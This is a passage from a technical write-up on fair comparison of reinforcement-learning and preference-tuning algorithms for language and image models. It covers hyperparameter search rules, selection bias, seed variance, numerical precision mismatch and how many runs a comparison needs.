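The best noise level may depend on the sampler, and the best values of many other settings depend on the loss. Giving every algorithm the same learning rate and β can therefore favor one of them, so a fair comparison needs a rule for choosing each algorithm's settings.

### The same number can mean a different update

DPO and IPO both train on pairs of answers and both have a setting called β. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer, minus the amount for the rejected one. The two losses are

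$$\text{DPO: } -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) \qquad\qquad \text{IPO: } \Big(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The slope of each loss determines how strongly training increases $\Delta$. At the start of training, when $\Delta = 0$, the magnitude of the slope is $\beta/2$ for DPO and $1/\beta$ for IPO.

| β | DPO's initial push | IPO's initial push | $\Delta$ at which IPO stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 10 | 5 |
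| 0.01 | 0.005 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 1,000 | 500 |

Lowering β weakens DPO's initial upward push on $\Delta$ and strengthens IPO's. An optimiser like Adam largely cancels differences in gradient size, but it doesn't change the value of $\Delta$ that minimises each loss. At β = 0.1, IPO pushes $\Delta$ back down once it passes 5, while DPO at that point still pushes it up with about three quarters of its initial strength.

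Other preference losses average the log-probability over the tokens of an answer. For a 200-token answer, this makes the value 200 times smaller than the sum, so β has to be larger to have the same effect. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) tuned eight preference losses on Qwen2.5-14B and found that the best β ranged from 0.00001 for Cal-DPO to 20 for SimPO.

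Clipping has the same problem. GSPO, a variant of GRPO, clips one ratio per answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios. *What Broke & Why* recommends a clip range of about 0.0003 for GSPO and warns that GRPO's usual 0.2 makes training fail immediately. A mean ratio of 1.0003 makes a 1,000-token answer 35% more probable. A mean ratio of 1.2 would make it about $10^{79}$ times as probable, so a clip range of 0.2 would almost never take effect.

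In image models, even the "KL penalty" differs between algorithms, so the same β would penalise different things in DiffusionNFT and AWM. DiffusionNFT's penalty, as the *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) gives it, is the squared difference between the policy's and the reference's predictions, $\|v_\theta - v_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2$. For the standard reverse process, the exact KL divergence would multiply this by $(1-t)/t$, which is 9 at $t=0.1$ and 0.11 at $t=0.9$. AWM also has a squared difference labelled a KL term, but *FewStepRL* (2026) points out that AWM measures it from the old policy. This term therefore limits how far the model moves in each round, without tying it to the base model.

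### Four rules for choosing settings

| Rule | Best case | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared settings | The losses are close relatives, and the question is what one change does | The settings may happen to suit one loss |
| Published defaults | The model, data and reward match the original paper's | The defaults may not suit a new model, and the new method usually gets extra tuning |
| Equal search budget | The question is which algorithm to choose with limited compute | The ranges may contain one algorithm's best settings and miss another's |
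| Tuning until gains stop | The question is what each algorithm can achieve at its best | It is expensive, and researchers may give up on a baseline sooner than on their own method |

Choi and colleagues used shared settings for most of their loss comparison. Published defaults at least account for the differences between algorithms. *SPS* (2026) ran DAPO and GSPO at the Swift library's recommended defaults, with upper clip limits of 0.28 and 0.0004 respectively. But a new method seldom has defaults, so its developers tune it. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) tried several values of β for its own method on SD3.5-M, but trained DiffusionNFT, AWM and a third baseline only once each, with their released settings except for AWM's batch size. Using released settings is reasonable for methods whose developers had already tuned them on SD3.5-M,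 but the new method still had more chances to get a good score.

Default settings are also meant for the complete algorithm. *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) started its ablation from a version of DiffusionNFT without the KL stabiliser. Training became unstable and failed after 60 GPU-hours, whereas the original DiffusionNFT was still working after 160.

### Spangher and colleagues' large comparison

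The largest test of the equal-budget rule for language models is *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* by Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025). It reports more than 3,500 training runs and 30,000 TPU-hours (TPUs are Google's AI chips). It gives the number of algorithms as seventeen in the abstract, sixteen in the introduction, and eighteen in the results table. The algorithms include PPO, GRPO, two versions of REINFORCE, an online version of DPO, older methods such as deep Q-networks (DQN), and best-of-N cloning, which trains the model to imitate the best of several sampled answers.

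Every run started from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters that had already learned the task by imitation. The runs covered three combinations of task and reward. A learned reward model scored outputs on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering requests helpfully and harmlessly. In separate summarisation runs, a rule scored each summary by its overlap with a human summary, with a penalty for length.

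For each algorithm, the researchers chose three hyperparameters and tried three values of each.

- The learning rate was $10^{-7}$, $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-5}$.
- The weight of the KL penalty was 0.05, 0.1 or 0.3.
- The third hyperparameter depended on the algorithm. For GRPO it was the group size, and for PPO the sampling temperature.

That gives 27 settings per algorithm for each combination. The researchers consulted the designers of the algorithms about the choices, which makes it less likely that they misused a baseline. They picked the best runs by reward and overlap with human summaries, then had a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model compare the answers from each of these runs with the starting model's on 200 prompts. The table gives win rates for some of the algorithms.

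| Algorithm | Summaries (%) | Helpfulness and harmlessness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| DPO (online) | 69 | 69 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68 | 58 |
| REINFORCE | 64 | 67 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| DQN | 35 | 42 |

Spangher and colleagues name IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N as the top performers. There is good evidence that DQN does badly in this setup. IPO's place among the top performers is doubtful because it barely beat its starting model on the second task. The order of the top performers is also uncertain, because the comparison used only 200 prompts and a judge that was right about 70% of the time.

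### What the grid may have missed

The paper lists the best settings of sixteen algorithms for each of the three combinations, 48 winners in all.

| Best learning rate | Number of winners |
|---|---|
| $10^{-7}$, the lowest in the grid | 33 |
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$, not in the stated grid | 9 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 6 |
| $10^{-5}$, the highest | 0 |

The best setting was at the edge of the grid in 33 of 48 cases, including every case for GRPO, DPO and both versions of REINFORCE, so the optimum in those cases may be outside the grid. PPO or GRPO might do better at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-8}$, but nobody tried it. The ranking therefore partly reflects which algorithms do well at $10^{-7}$.

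At the other end of the range, *What Broke & Why* reports that a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ makes small models collapse, which would explain why that rate never won. If so, a third of the runs could not have won, and each algorithm effectively had 18 settings across two learning rates.

The nine winners at $5 \times 10^{-7}$ mean that either some algorithms received extra trials or the paper describes the grid incompletely. Something seems to be missing from the description, since 27 settings, three combinations and eighteen algorithms make only 1,458 runs, less than half of the reported total. Without the full list of runs, readers can't confirm that the search budgets were equal.

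Spangher and colleagues also conclude that weaker KL penalties tend to work better. But the winners split almost evenly among the three weights, with 17 at 0.05, 16 at 0.1 and 15 at 0.3, as they would if the weight made no difference. The weight may still matter for some algorithms, since DQN did best at 0.3 every time and actor-critic at 0.05.

The best setting for DPO on summaries has a β of 0. In the standard DPO loss, β = 0 makes the gradient zero and the model learns nothing, so this β must be defined differently. Anyone who copied the value into another library would get a model that doesn't train.

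### The best of 27 equally good runs

Searching also inflates the winning setting's score. Suppose an algorithm has a true score of 70 at every setting, and the scores of individual runs are normally distributed around 70 with a standard deviation of one point. A single run has a 2.3% chance of scoring above 72, but the chance that at least one of 27 runs does so is 46%. The expected best score keeps rising as the number of trials grows.

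| Trials | Expected score of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 |
| 3 | 70.8 |
| 4 | 71.0 |
| 12 | 71.6 |
| 27 | 72.0 |

If researchers try 27 settings for a new method and run a baseline once, the new method will look about two points better even if the two are equally good. Smaller imbalances have less effect but are common. *ξ-DPO* (2026) lists search ranges with three settings for DPO, four for IPO and 12 for R-DPO. With the same random variation, the extra trials alone would give R-DPO a 0.8-point advantage over DPO.

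Equal budgets remove this advantage only if the algorithms are equally noisy. If one algorithm's runs have a standard deviation of two points, the best of 27 runs will overstate its performance by about four points.

The remedy is to retrain the winning setting with new seeds and score it on prompts that were not used in the search. In the example, five new runs would average about 70, with a standard error of 0.45. Rerunning the top two or three settings is better still, because the true best may have scored lower in the search by chance.

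The remedy requires both retraining and new evaluation prompts. Suppose training randomness causes 64% of the variance in the search and the choice of evaluation prompts causes 36%. Then about 1.3 of the winner's two extra points come from a lucky training run and 0.7 from lucky prompts. Scoring the same checkpoint on new prompts removes only the 0.7. Retraining and scoring on the old prompts removes the 1.3 but may leave some of the 0.7 if the setting happens to suit those prompts.

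Claims about which algorithm is easiest to tune need the same check. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) trained small control policies with PPO, GRPO and a new comparison-based method, using nine combinations of learning rate and number of updates. A first sweep with three seeds suggested that the new method was the least sensitive to its settings, but a preregistered test with ten seeds did not support this. PPO's sensitivity depended on the task. Its worst setting achieved 54% of the improvement of its best setting on a simulated moon-landing task, and 92% on Acrobot.

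### Expected best score

A single best score doesn't show how much searching it took. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed reporting the expected best score for every number of trials. A researcher who has run $N$ random settings can calculate this without further training.

If a random trial scores at most $v$ with probability $P(V \le v)$, then all of $n$ independent trials do so with probability $P(V \le v)^n$. The probability that the best of them is exactly $v$ is the difference between this and the probability that all score below $v$. The expected best is therefore

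$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n] = \sum_v v\,\big(P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n\big)$$

The researcher estimates each probability by the share of the $N$ observed scores at or below $v$.

Suppose five random settings of algorithm A score 60, 61, 62, 63 and 64, and five of algorithm B score 40, 50, 60, 66 and 70. For $n = 2$, the formula weights each algorithm's five scores, from lowest to highest, by 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36.

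| Trials | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0 | 57.2 |
| 2 | 62.8 | 63.3 |
| 3 | 63.2 | 65.9 |
| 5 | 63.6 | 68.1 |

A is the better choice for someone who can do only one run, but B is better with three. Readers could not tell this from a paper that reported only the best scores, 64 and 70.

Dodge and colleagues found such a crossing when they tried 50 random settings each for logistic regression and a convolutional neural network on classifying the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy until about 10 trials, when the neural network overtook it. None of the 50 randomly chosen papers they checked from a 2018 language-processing conference reported everything they recommend.

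The formula assumes that the same observed score can be drawn more than once, so it gives B 68.1 for five trials even though the best of the five was 70. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) analyses this estimator in detail. The formula also assumes that settings are chosen independently at random, so it doesn't strictly apply to a grid or to a search that chooses settings based on earlier trials.

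The curve also doesn't separate real improvement from luck. Even for the 27 equally good settings above, the true curve would rise by two points, and doubling the search to 54 trials would add about 0.3 more. A practical stopping point for the fourth rule is therefore when doubling the number of trials improves the best score by no more than about a third of the standard deviation between runs, since an improvement that small could easily be chance.

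### Eight preference losses after tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues came closer than most to tuning until results stopped improving, using 651 GPU-days. They compared eight offline preference losses, usually trying at least six values of β and three or four learning rates for each. They also added a β to ORPO and ASFT, which originally had none, and moved both losses out of the ordinary fine-tuning stage into a separate one, like the others.

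Tuning that β instead of leaving it at 1 raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points and ORPO's by 7.0 on summaries by a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. After tuning, all eight losses scored between 87% and 93%. With β fixed at 1, ASFT would have looked far worse than the other losses, mostly because of that setting.

Differences remained on a harder task, general chat with Llama 3.1 8B. The results below are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Pairwise losses depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores, while pointwise losses raise one score and lower the other separately.

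| Loss | Type | Settings in the stated ranges | Best run (%) | Mean of best three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | pairwise | 24 | 28.3 | 25.7 |
| IPO | pairwise | 18 | 28.2 | 27.1 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 7 | 27.7 | 27.0 |
| DPO | pairwise | 18 | 26.8 | 26.2 |
| NCA | pointwise | 36 | 23.2 | 22.5 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 24 | 23.2 | 22.8 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 28 | 23.2 | 22.5 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 24 | 20.8 | 20.3 |

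ORPO ranks first by its best run but last among the pairwise losses by the mean of its best three, so the order within that group means little. The gap between the groups is much more convincing. Every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one by both measures, even though the pointwise losses had more trials in total (112, compared with 67), which should have given them an advantage.

The same gap appeared with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and, more narrowly, with Qwen2.5-14B on mathematics, but not clearly with the smaller Llama model. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity on changing the average score for each prompt. These results are for offline training, and the ranking might change with fresh data. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained 20 variants of DPO with five seeds each and also concludes that changing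 the loss usually helps very little.

Even in this search, the best learning rate was often the highest or lowest one tried. On Llama 3.1 8B, DPO and IPO did best at the highest rate, $10^{-6}$, and three pointwise losses did best at the lowest, $3 \times 10^{-7}$. The researchers skipped the lowest rate for DPO and IPO because results got worse as the rate fell, which was also a reason to try rates above $10^{-6}$. On Qwen2.5-14B, seven of the eight losses did best at the lowest rate. So the scores are good estimates of what each loss can do within these ranges, but some losses might do better outside them.

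### When settings from one model fail on another

A smaller study suggests that tuning results often don't carry over to other models, which makes extensive tuning harder to justify. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. GRPO did best with a KL weight of 0.0075 or 0.01 and clearly worse at 0.04, the value that DeepSeek had used for a 7-billion-parameter model. The published-defaults rule would therefore have put GRPO at a disadvantage in the comparison.

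DAPO gave the best overall results, but only without its dynamic sampling, which added more than 25% to the time per step. The tuned version that won therefore differed from the published algorithm. Lian also varied one setting at a time, although he notes that a stronger KL penalty can offset the noise from small groups. The best KL weight may therefore depend on the group size, and separate sweeps could miss the best combination.

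Choices like these can decide a close comparison. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same game and got a reward of 0.567 with PPO and 0.575 with GRPO. A different KL weight or learning rate for either algorithm could easily reverse that order.

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) measured how well settings transfer by training five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with DPO alone and varying the learning rate and β. At 4 billion parameters, the best setting beat the worst by about 295 points of Elo, a rating based on head-to-head wins, while DPO's whole improvement over the starting model was 176 points. The worst settings made the model worse than it was before training, so almost any method could look good against a badly tuned DPO baseline.

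Settings that worked well on the two smallest models tended to work badly on the three larger ones. Judged by the average over all benchmarks, the best setting for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst of the nine shared settings for the 4-billion one. The training data mattered as much as model size, since at 8 and 14 billion parameters the best of the nine settings on one preference dataset was the worst on another.

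The best setting also depends on the score used to choose it. At 4 billion parameters, a learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-7}$ did best on chat benchmarks, while one five times as high did best on fixed tests of knowledge and reasoning. Validation loss, which takes almost no compute to measure, was a poor guide to either. For a fair comparison, researchers should therefore tune every algorithm on the same score and choose that score before they see the results.

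Short runs can reduce the compute this takes. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of settings after about 30% of training resembled the final one, with rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.90 for the three smallest models, 0.76 at 8 billion parameters and 0.63 at 14 billion. They trained each setting with only one seed, so some of the differences between settings may be noise. They advise using short runs to rule out weaker settings, and testing a wider range of values when the best one is at the edge of the range.

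Giving each algorithm 27 trials at 30% of the full length, then five full runs of its best setting, takes about as much compute as 13 full runs, instead of 32 if every trial ran to full length. Short trials are safer for choosing among settings of one algorithm than for choosing between algorithms, because an algorithm that starts slowly may still finish ahead.

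## Measuring how much results vary between runs

If researchers train a model five times with an algorithm's best setting, they will usually get five different scores, even with the same code on the same machines. The more those scores vary, the larger the gap between two algorithms has to be to count as evidence that one is better.

### What the seed controls

Training programs draw random numbers at several points. They shuffle the prompts, sample the rollouts and, if dropout is on, switch off random parts of the network at each update. The image library verl-omni also draws the starting values of LoRA adapters from a Gaussian distribution by default. When training an image model, the program also draws the noise that each image starts from, the fresh noise that an SDE sampler adds while generating the image and, in losses such as AWM's, the noise that it mixes into finished images.

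Papers differ in which of these the seed changes. *WinDOM* (2026), which trains a small model to find the right place to click on a screen, describes this in unusual detail. Its seed selects 8,000 prompts from a larger pool, sets their order and controls the rollouts, but every run starts from a byte-identical checkpoint. Three GRPO runs ended within 0.4 to 0.9 points of one another, depending on the test. In *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026), the seed changes only the data order and the rollouts. *MLToolBench* (2026), which trains agents to do machine-learning work, starts every run from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, so the spread between its runs excludes any variation from repeating the fine-tuning.

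*PRIOR* (2026), which studies models that use tools to answer questions about images, ran the same GRPO configuration from two checkpoints trained on different demonstrations.

| Source | Training | Score | Standard deviation over three seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* | DAPO, 9B model | average of 14 benchmarks | 0.32 |
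| *MLToolBench* | outcome-only RL, 35B model | task success | 1.0 |
| *PRIOR*, first checkpoint | GRPO, 7B model | five benchmarks pooled | 1.08 |
| *PRIOR*, second checkpoint | GRPO, 7B model | five benchmarks pooled | 0.19 |

So GRPO's seed variance depends on the checkpoint and on which score is used, and researchers can't look up a single value for it. The runs with a pooled spread of 1.08 points, for example, varied by 3.36 points on one of the five benchmarks.

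### Why the same seed can give a different run

Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The order in which GPU software adds numbers depends partly on how many requests it is processing at once, so the same request can get slightly different probabilities in a batch of 8 and a batch of 200.

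Thinking Machines gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token. Without random sampling, the answers should have been identical, but the model produced 80 different ones. All 1,000 answers shared the same first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". All 1,000 were identical when the model ran with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size.

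The fix makes the software slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 after some work on one component. The improved version still takes 1.6 times as long as the standard software, but much of the slowdown came from code that had not been optimised yet.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or type of GPUs can also change a model's answers, especially for reasoning models, where a small early difference can change the rest of the answer. This may be why Chaudhry's scores varied by up to 2.3 points between machines. Training has another source of variation, because some software for computing gradients adds numbers in whatever order the GPU's cores finish.

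Deterministic software helps with debugging because a researcher can replay a failed run exactly. But a run that can be repeated from its seed is still only one draw from the distribution of possible results, so it is no more representative than a run that can't be repeated.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Most language-model training uses two programs: a fast engine such as vLLM generates the rollouts, and a separate one computes the gradients. Both hold the same weights, but they do the arithmetic differently and so assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Call the sampler's probability $\mu$ and the trainer's $\pi$. The policy gradient then becomes

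$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[A(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The rollouts come from $\mu$, but the gradient is computed for $\pi$, so training is slightly off-policy even when every rollout is fresh. Weighting each rollout by $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$ would correct this, but that ratio is a product over all the tokens, so small errors in the token probabilities compound.

*Relax* (2026) measured the average gap between the two log-probabilities on Qwen3-4B. It was 0.0122 per token in BF16, the usual 16-bit number format, and 0.0016 in FP16, an older one. If the errors were independent and roughly normal, a 1,000-token answer would typically have a ratio off by a factor of about 1.6 in BF16 and 1.07 in FP16. BF16 uses more of its 16 bits for range and fewer for precision, so the next number it can represent after 1 is 1.0078, compared with 1.00098 in FP16.

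Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) traced one way the gap stops learning. In its trivial task, a small Qwen model earned more reward for shorter answers. With the sampler in BF16 and the trainer computing in the more precise FP32, the model didn't learn at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. It did learn when both computed in FP32, or when the trainer kept FP32 weights but calculated in BF16. In these runs, the sampler and trainer needed to compute at the same precision, and extra precision on one side did harm.

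Rounding disrupted learning through clipping. PPO-style losses exclude a token once its probability ratio has moved too far in the direction of the update. By step 50, rounding alone had put the ratio off by more than 10% for about a quarter of tokens, so the loss was excluding tokens whose probability under the policy had barely changed. Learning resumed when Hugging Face removed the effect of rounding from the ratio without changing the gradient calculation.

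Image training needs even more precision in the ratio. verl-omni's *GRPO-Guard*, a page on a variant of Flow-GRPO, suggests a clip range of 0.000002. A ratio could be well outside that range and still round to exactly 1 in either 16-bit format, so it would not be clipped.

### The dispute over FP16

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu et al., October 2025) argued that BF16 is the root cause of the mismatch and that switching both the training and inference engines to FP16 nearly eliminates it. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li et al., February 2026) reported a similar collapse under FP16 and prevented it by lowering the learning rate during training.

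| | Qi and colleagues, main test | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base |
| Mathematics problems | 1,460 | about 13,000 |
| Rollouts per batch | 512 | 1,024 |
| Updates per batch | 4 | 1 |
| With BF16 | GRPO collapsed after peaking at 73% or 84% | 4B model collapsed at about step 300 |
| With FP16 | stable, 99% training accuracy | similar collapse |

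Qi and colleagues chose problems that the model initially solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound algorithm ought to reach nearly 100% on them. GRPO's two peaks come from two training libraries. The only correction that kept BF16 training stable discards whole answers with a large mismatch. It reached 95% on the training problems and 34% on the AIME 2024 competition, while FP16 reached 99% and 39%. Moving the sampler to FP32 while keeping the trainer in BF16 also made training stable, but sampling took nearly three times as long. FP16 also did better than BF16 with LoRA, with a 14-billion-parameter model and with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

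Zhang and colleagues think the mismatch results from how training updates the weights. In their runs, the gradients became noisier as the mismatch grew, and cutting the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ suppressed the mismatch. Because a rate that low slows early learning, they start at the higher rate and use a jump in answer length as a warning sign. Answers grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 near step 110 on the smaller model and step 90 on the larger. Their schedule halves the rate at intervals of about 1.8 times the step where the jump occurs, down to a tenth of the original rate, and it kept both models stable. On the smaller model, halving every 250 steps instead of every 204 only delayed the collapse.

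The two results don't strictly contradict each other. FP16 reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it, and when answers suddenly triple in length, the remaining errors can build up over more tokens. Smaller updates could help whether the original problem is rounding or ordinary gradient noise.

A better test removes the mismatch between sampler and trainer entirely. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) built a sampler, VeXact, whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. With plain REINFORCE on a 30-billion-parameter model, training reward in the vLLM run began to fall after step 280, dropping from 0.574 to 0.255, while the VeXact run kept improving and reached 0.753. A smaller model trained with GRPO showed the same difference on three seeds. Thinking Machines likewise found that a run with no correction collapsed,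 while one with identical sampler and trainer probabilities trained smoothly.

These experiments are good evidence that mismatch alone can make training collapse. They don't show that it caused the collapse under FP16, because neither experiment repeated Zhang and colleagues' setup. One could settle this by training their models with BF16, FP16 and an exact sampler, each with a constant learning rate and with their schedule. If training with the exact sampler stays stable at the constant rate, mismatch caused the collapse and FP16 didn't remove enough of it. If that run collapses too, the cause is something else in the optimisation.

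Each combination would need at least four seeds. If all three BF16 runs collapse and none of the three exact runs does, a two-sided test gives $p = 0.10$. With four runs of each and the same pattern, it gives $p = 0.03$.

In the FP16 paper, algorithms trained in BF16 differed widely in how long they trained before collapsing and how high they scored, but Qi and colleagues could hardly tell them apart in FP16. For comparing algorithms, this result may matter more than the dispute, because a ranking made in BF16 may be a ranking of how well each loss tolerates rounding errors. That would fit Khatri and colleagues' finding that DAPO's lower ceiling disappeared in a recipe with a more precise final layer. Precision can also change what an algorithm does. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), DAPO's outputs became steadily less varied in BF16, but more varied after a switch to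 FP16 and a fix to the rounding of log-probabilities.

Results aren't always this sensitive. In the *Relax* test, the FP16 run learned faster at first, but the final rewards differed by less than 0.03. A comparison should at least use the same precision and engines for every algorithm and log the mismatch throughout training.

### A seed effect larger than any recipe change

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) describes what can happen when researchers measure seed variance late. The researchers were fine-tuning models to reason in Greek. When accuracy didn't improve, they spent several weeks treating this as a data problem and built five more training sets. Eventually they retrained one 35-billion-parameter Qwen configuration, changing only the seed, which set the order of the data and the starting values of the LoRA adapter.

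| Seed | Accuracy (%) | Answers without the requested final line (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 10 |
| 43 | 68.7 | 41 |
| 44 | 76.4 | 3 |

The range of 7.7 points was larger than the effect of any data or recipe change they had tested. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, so the difference between two single runs of the same recipe would have a standard deviation of about 6.2 points. Their largest gap between two single runs was 6.3 points.

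These runs used supervised fine-tuning, and the reinforcement-learning runs in the earlier table varied much less, so the standard deviation of 4.4 points shouldn't be assumed for GRPO. It is also imprecise, because with only three runs the 95% confidence interval extends from 2.3 to 27.7 points. The bad run seems to have done poorly because it often left out the answer line that the scoring program looked for. Other measurements varied little between runs. For example, the median length of the model's reasoning was 132, 148 and 152 words.

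One effect on accuracy did survive. Across 15 separately trained models, the six trained only on reasoning examples averaged 73.6%, while the nine trained further on a mix of reasoning examples and ordinary conversations averaged 66.7%. Kirouane and Petrocheilos asked how often randomly dividing the 15 scores into groups of six and nine would produce a gap this large. About 4 of the 5,005 possible divisions did ($p = 0.0008$). But the models were also trained on different versions of the data. When the researchers shuffled scores only among models with the same version, 16 arrangements remained and $p$ rose to 0.125. The effect is probably real, but a balanced set of new runs would be much better evidence.

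### Training variance and evaluation variance

Two things make a measured score vary. Training with another seed produces a different model, and scoring the same model again can produce a different number because the model samples its answers. If training contributes a standard deviation $\sigma_T$ and each evaluation contributes $\sigma_E$, the average over $R$ training runs, each evaluated $m$ times, has the standard error

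$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{R\,m}}$$

More evaluations shrink only the second term. Suppose training varies by 2 points and evaluation by 1.5.

| Training runs | Evaluations of each | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 100 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 100 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.79 |

Two training runs scored once each give a better estimate of an algorithm's performance than one run scored 100 times. With the single run, the researcher would also underestimate the uncertainty, calculating a standard error of 0.15 points when the uncertainty about the algorithm is 2 points.

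Repeated evaluations are still worth running, especially on a small benchmark where $\sigma_E$ is large, because they take little compute and let us separate variation due to training from variation due to evaluation. If scores from different training runs have a standard deviation of 2.5 points and repeated scores of one checkpoint have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard deviation due to training is $\sqrt{2.5^2 - 1.5^2} = 2$ points.

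### How many runs a comparison needs

The table below gives the smallest true difference that a standard t-test would have an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% significance level, if each algorithm's scores vary by 2 points between runs.

| Runs per algorithm | Smallest detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 2.6 |
| 64 | 1.0 |

Many papers report gains of one or two points from three seeds or fewer. With this much variation, three seeds would usually miss a real gain of that size. The gain that a given number of seeds can detect scales with the spread, so with a spread of half a point, three seeds could detect a 1.5-point gain. With a spread of 5 points, detecting a 3-point gain would take about 45 seeds per algorithm.

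A common shortcut gives the number of runs per algorithm as

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference to detect, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs, and the two $z$ values add up to 2.8 for the standards used here. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used it with a stricter 90% chance of detection and got about 11 seeds per recipe for their 6.3-point effect and 40 for one of 3.2 points. The formula assumes that the researcher already knows $\sigma$. With three runs it would suggest that a difference of 4.6 points is detectable, when the real figure is 6.1.

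The same arithmetic applies to the unresolved 0.01 gap between Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT on GenEval. Choi and colleagues' three PEPG runs scored 0.95 ± 0.01. If that ±0.01 is a standard deviation and the other two methods vary as much, detecting a 0.01 gap would take about 17 runs of each. Choi and colleagues measured 423 GPU-hours for Flow-GRPO to reach 0.95, so the 17 Flow-GRPO runs alone would take about 7,200 GPU-hours.

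Their timing results show that three runs may be too few to tell which method is faster. PEPG took 90.0 ± 4.5 GPU-hours and PAR took 101.7 ± 9.6. If the ± figures are standard deviations here too, the 95% interval for PEPG's saving over PAR is about −8 to +32 GPU-hours, so PAR could be the faster method.

### Pairing runs by seed

Researchers often give both algorithms the same seeds and analyse the difference within each pair. If the two scores have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and correlation $r$, the variance of the difference is

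$$\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2r\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

Pairing runs by seed helps if seeds that give one algorithm a higher score tend to do the same for the other. If each algorithm's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and the correlation between them is 0.5, pairing reduces the standard deviation of the difference from 2.8 to 2 points.

*Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* paired its method, VEP-RL, with DAPO on three seeds.

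| Seed | DAPO | VEP-RL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 84.64 | 87.88 | 3.24 |
| 43 | 84.18 | 87.88 | 3.70 |
| 44 | 84.79 | 87.29 | 2.50 |

The paired 95% interval for the gain is 1.64 to 4.65 points, with $p = 0.012$. An unpaired test on the same numbers gives a narrower interval, 2.4 to 3.9. DAPO's best seed was VEP-RL's worst, so the two methods' scores were negatively correlated and pairing made the estimate less precise. Pairing also leaves less information for estimating the spread, because it uses three differences instead of six separate runs.

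This is expected for online algorithms, because their rollouts diverge after the first update even when they share a seed. Pairing is more likely to help offline algorithms, which use the same data throughout training. Pairing is also more dependable at evaluation, where both models can be given the same questions or the same starting noise for images.

*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) shows how results from a single seed can mislead. It compares GRPO with Cue-GRPO, a variant that gives more credit to rare correct solutions. Pass@1 is the chance that one answer is right, and pass@256 is the chance that at least one of 256 answers is right.

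| Seed | Cue-GRPO's lead at pass@1 (points) | Cue-GRPO's lead at pass@256 (points) |
|---|---|---|
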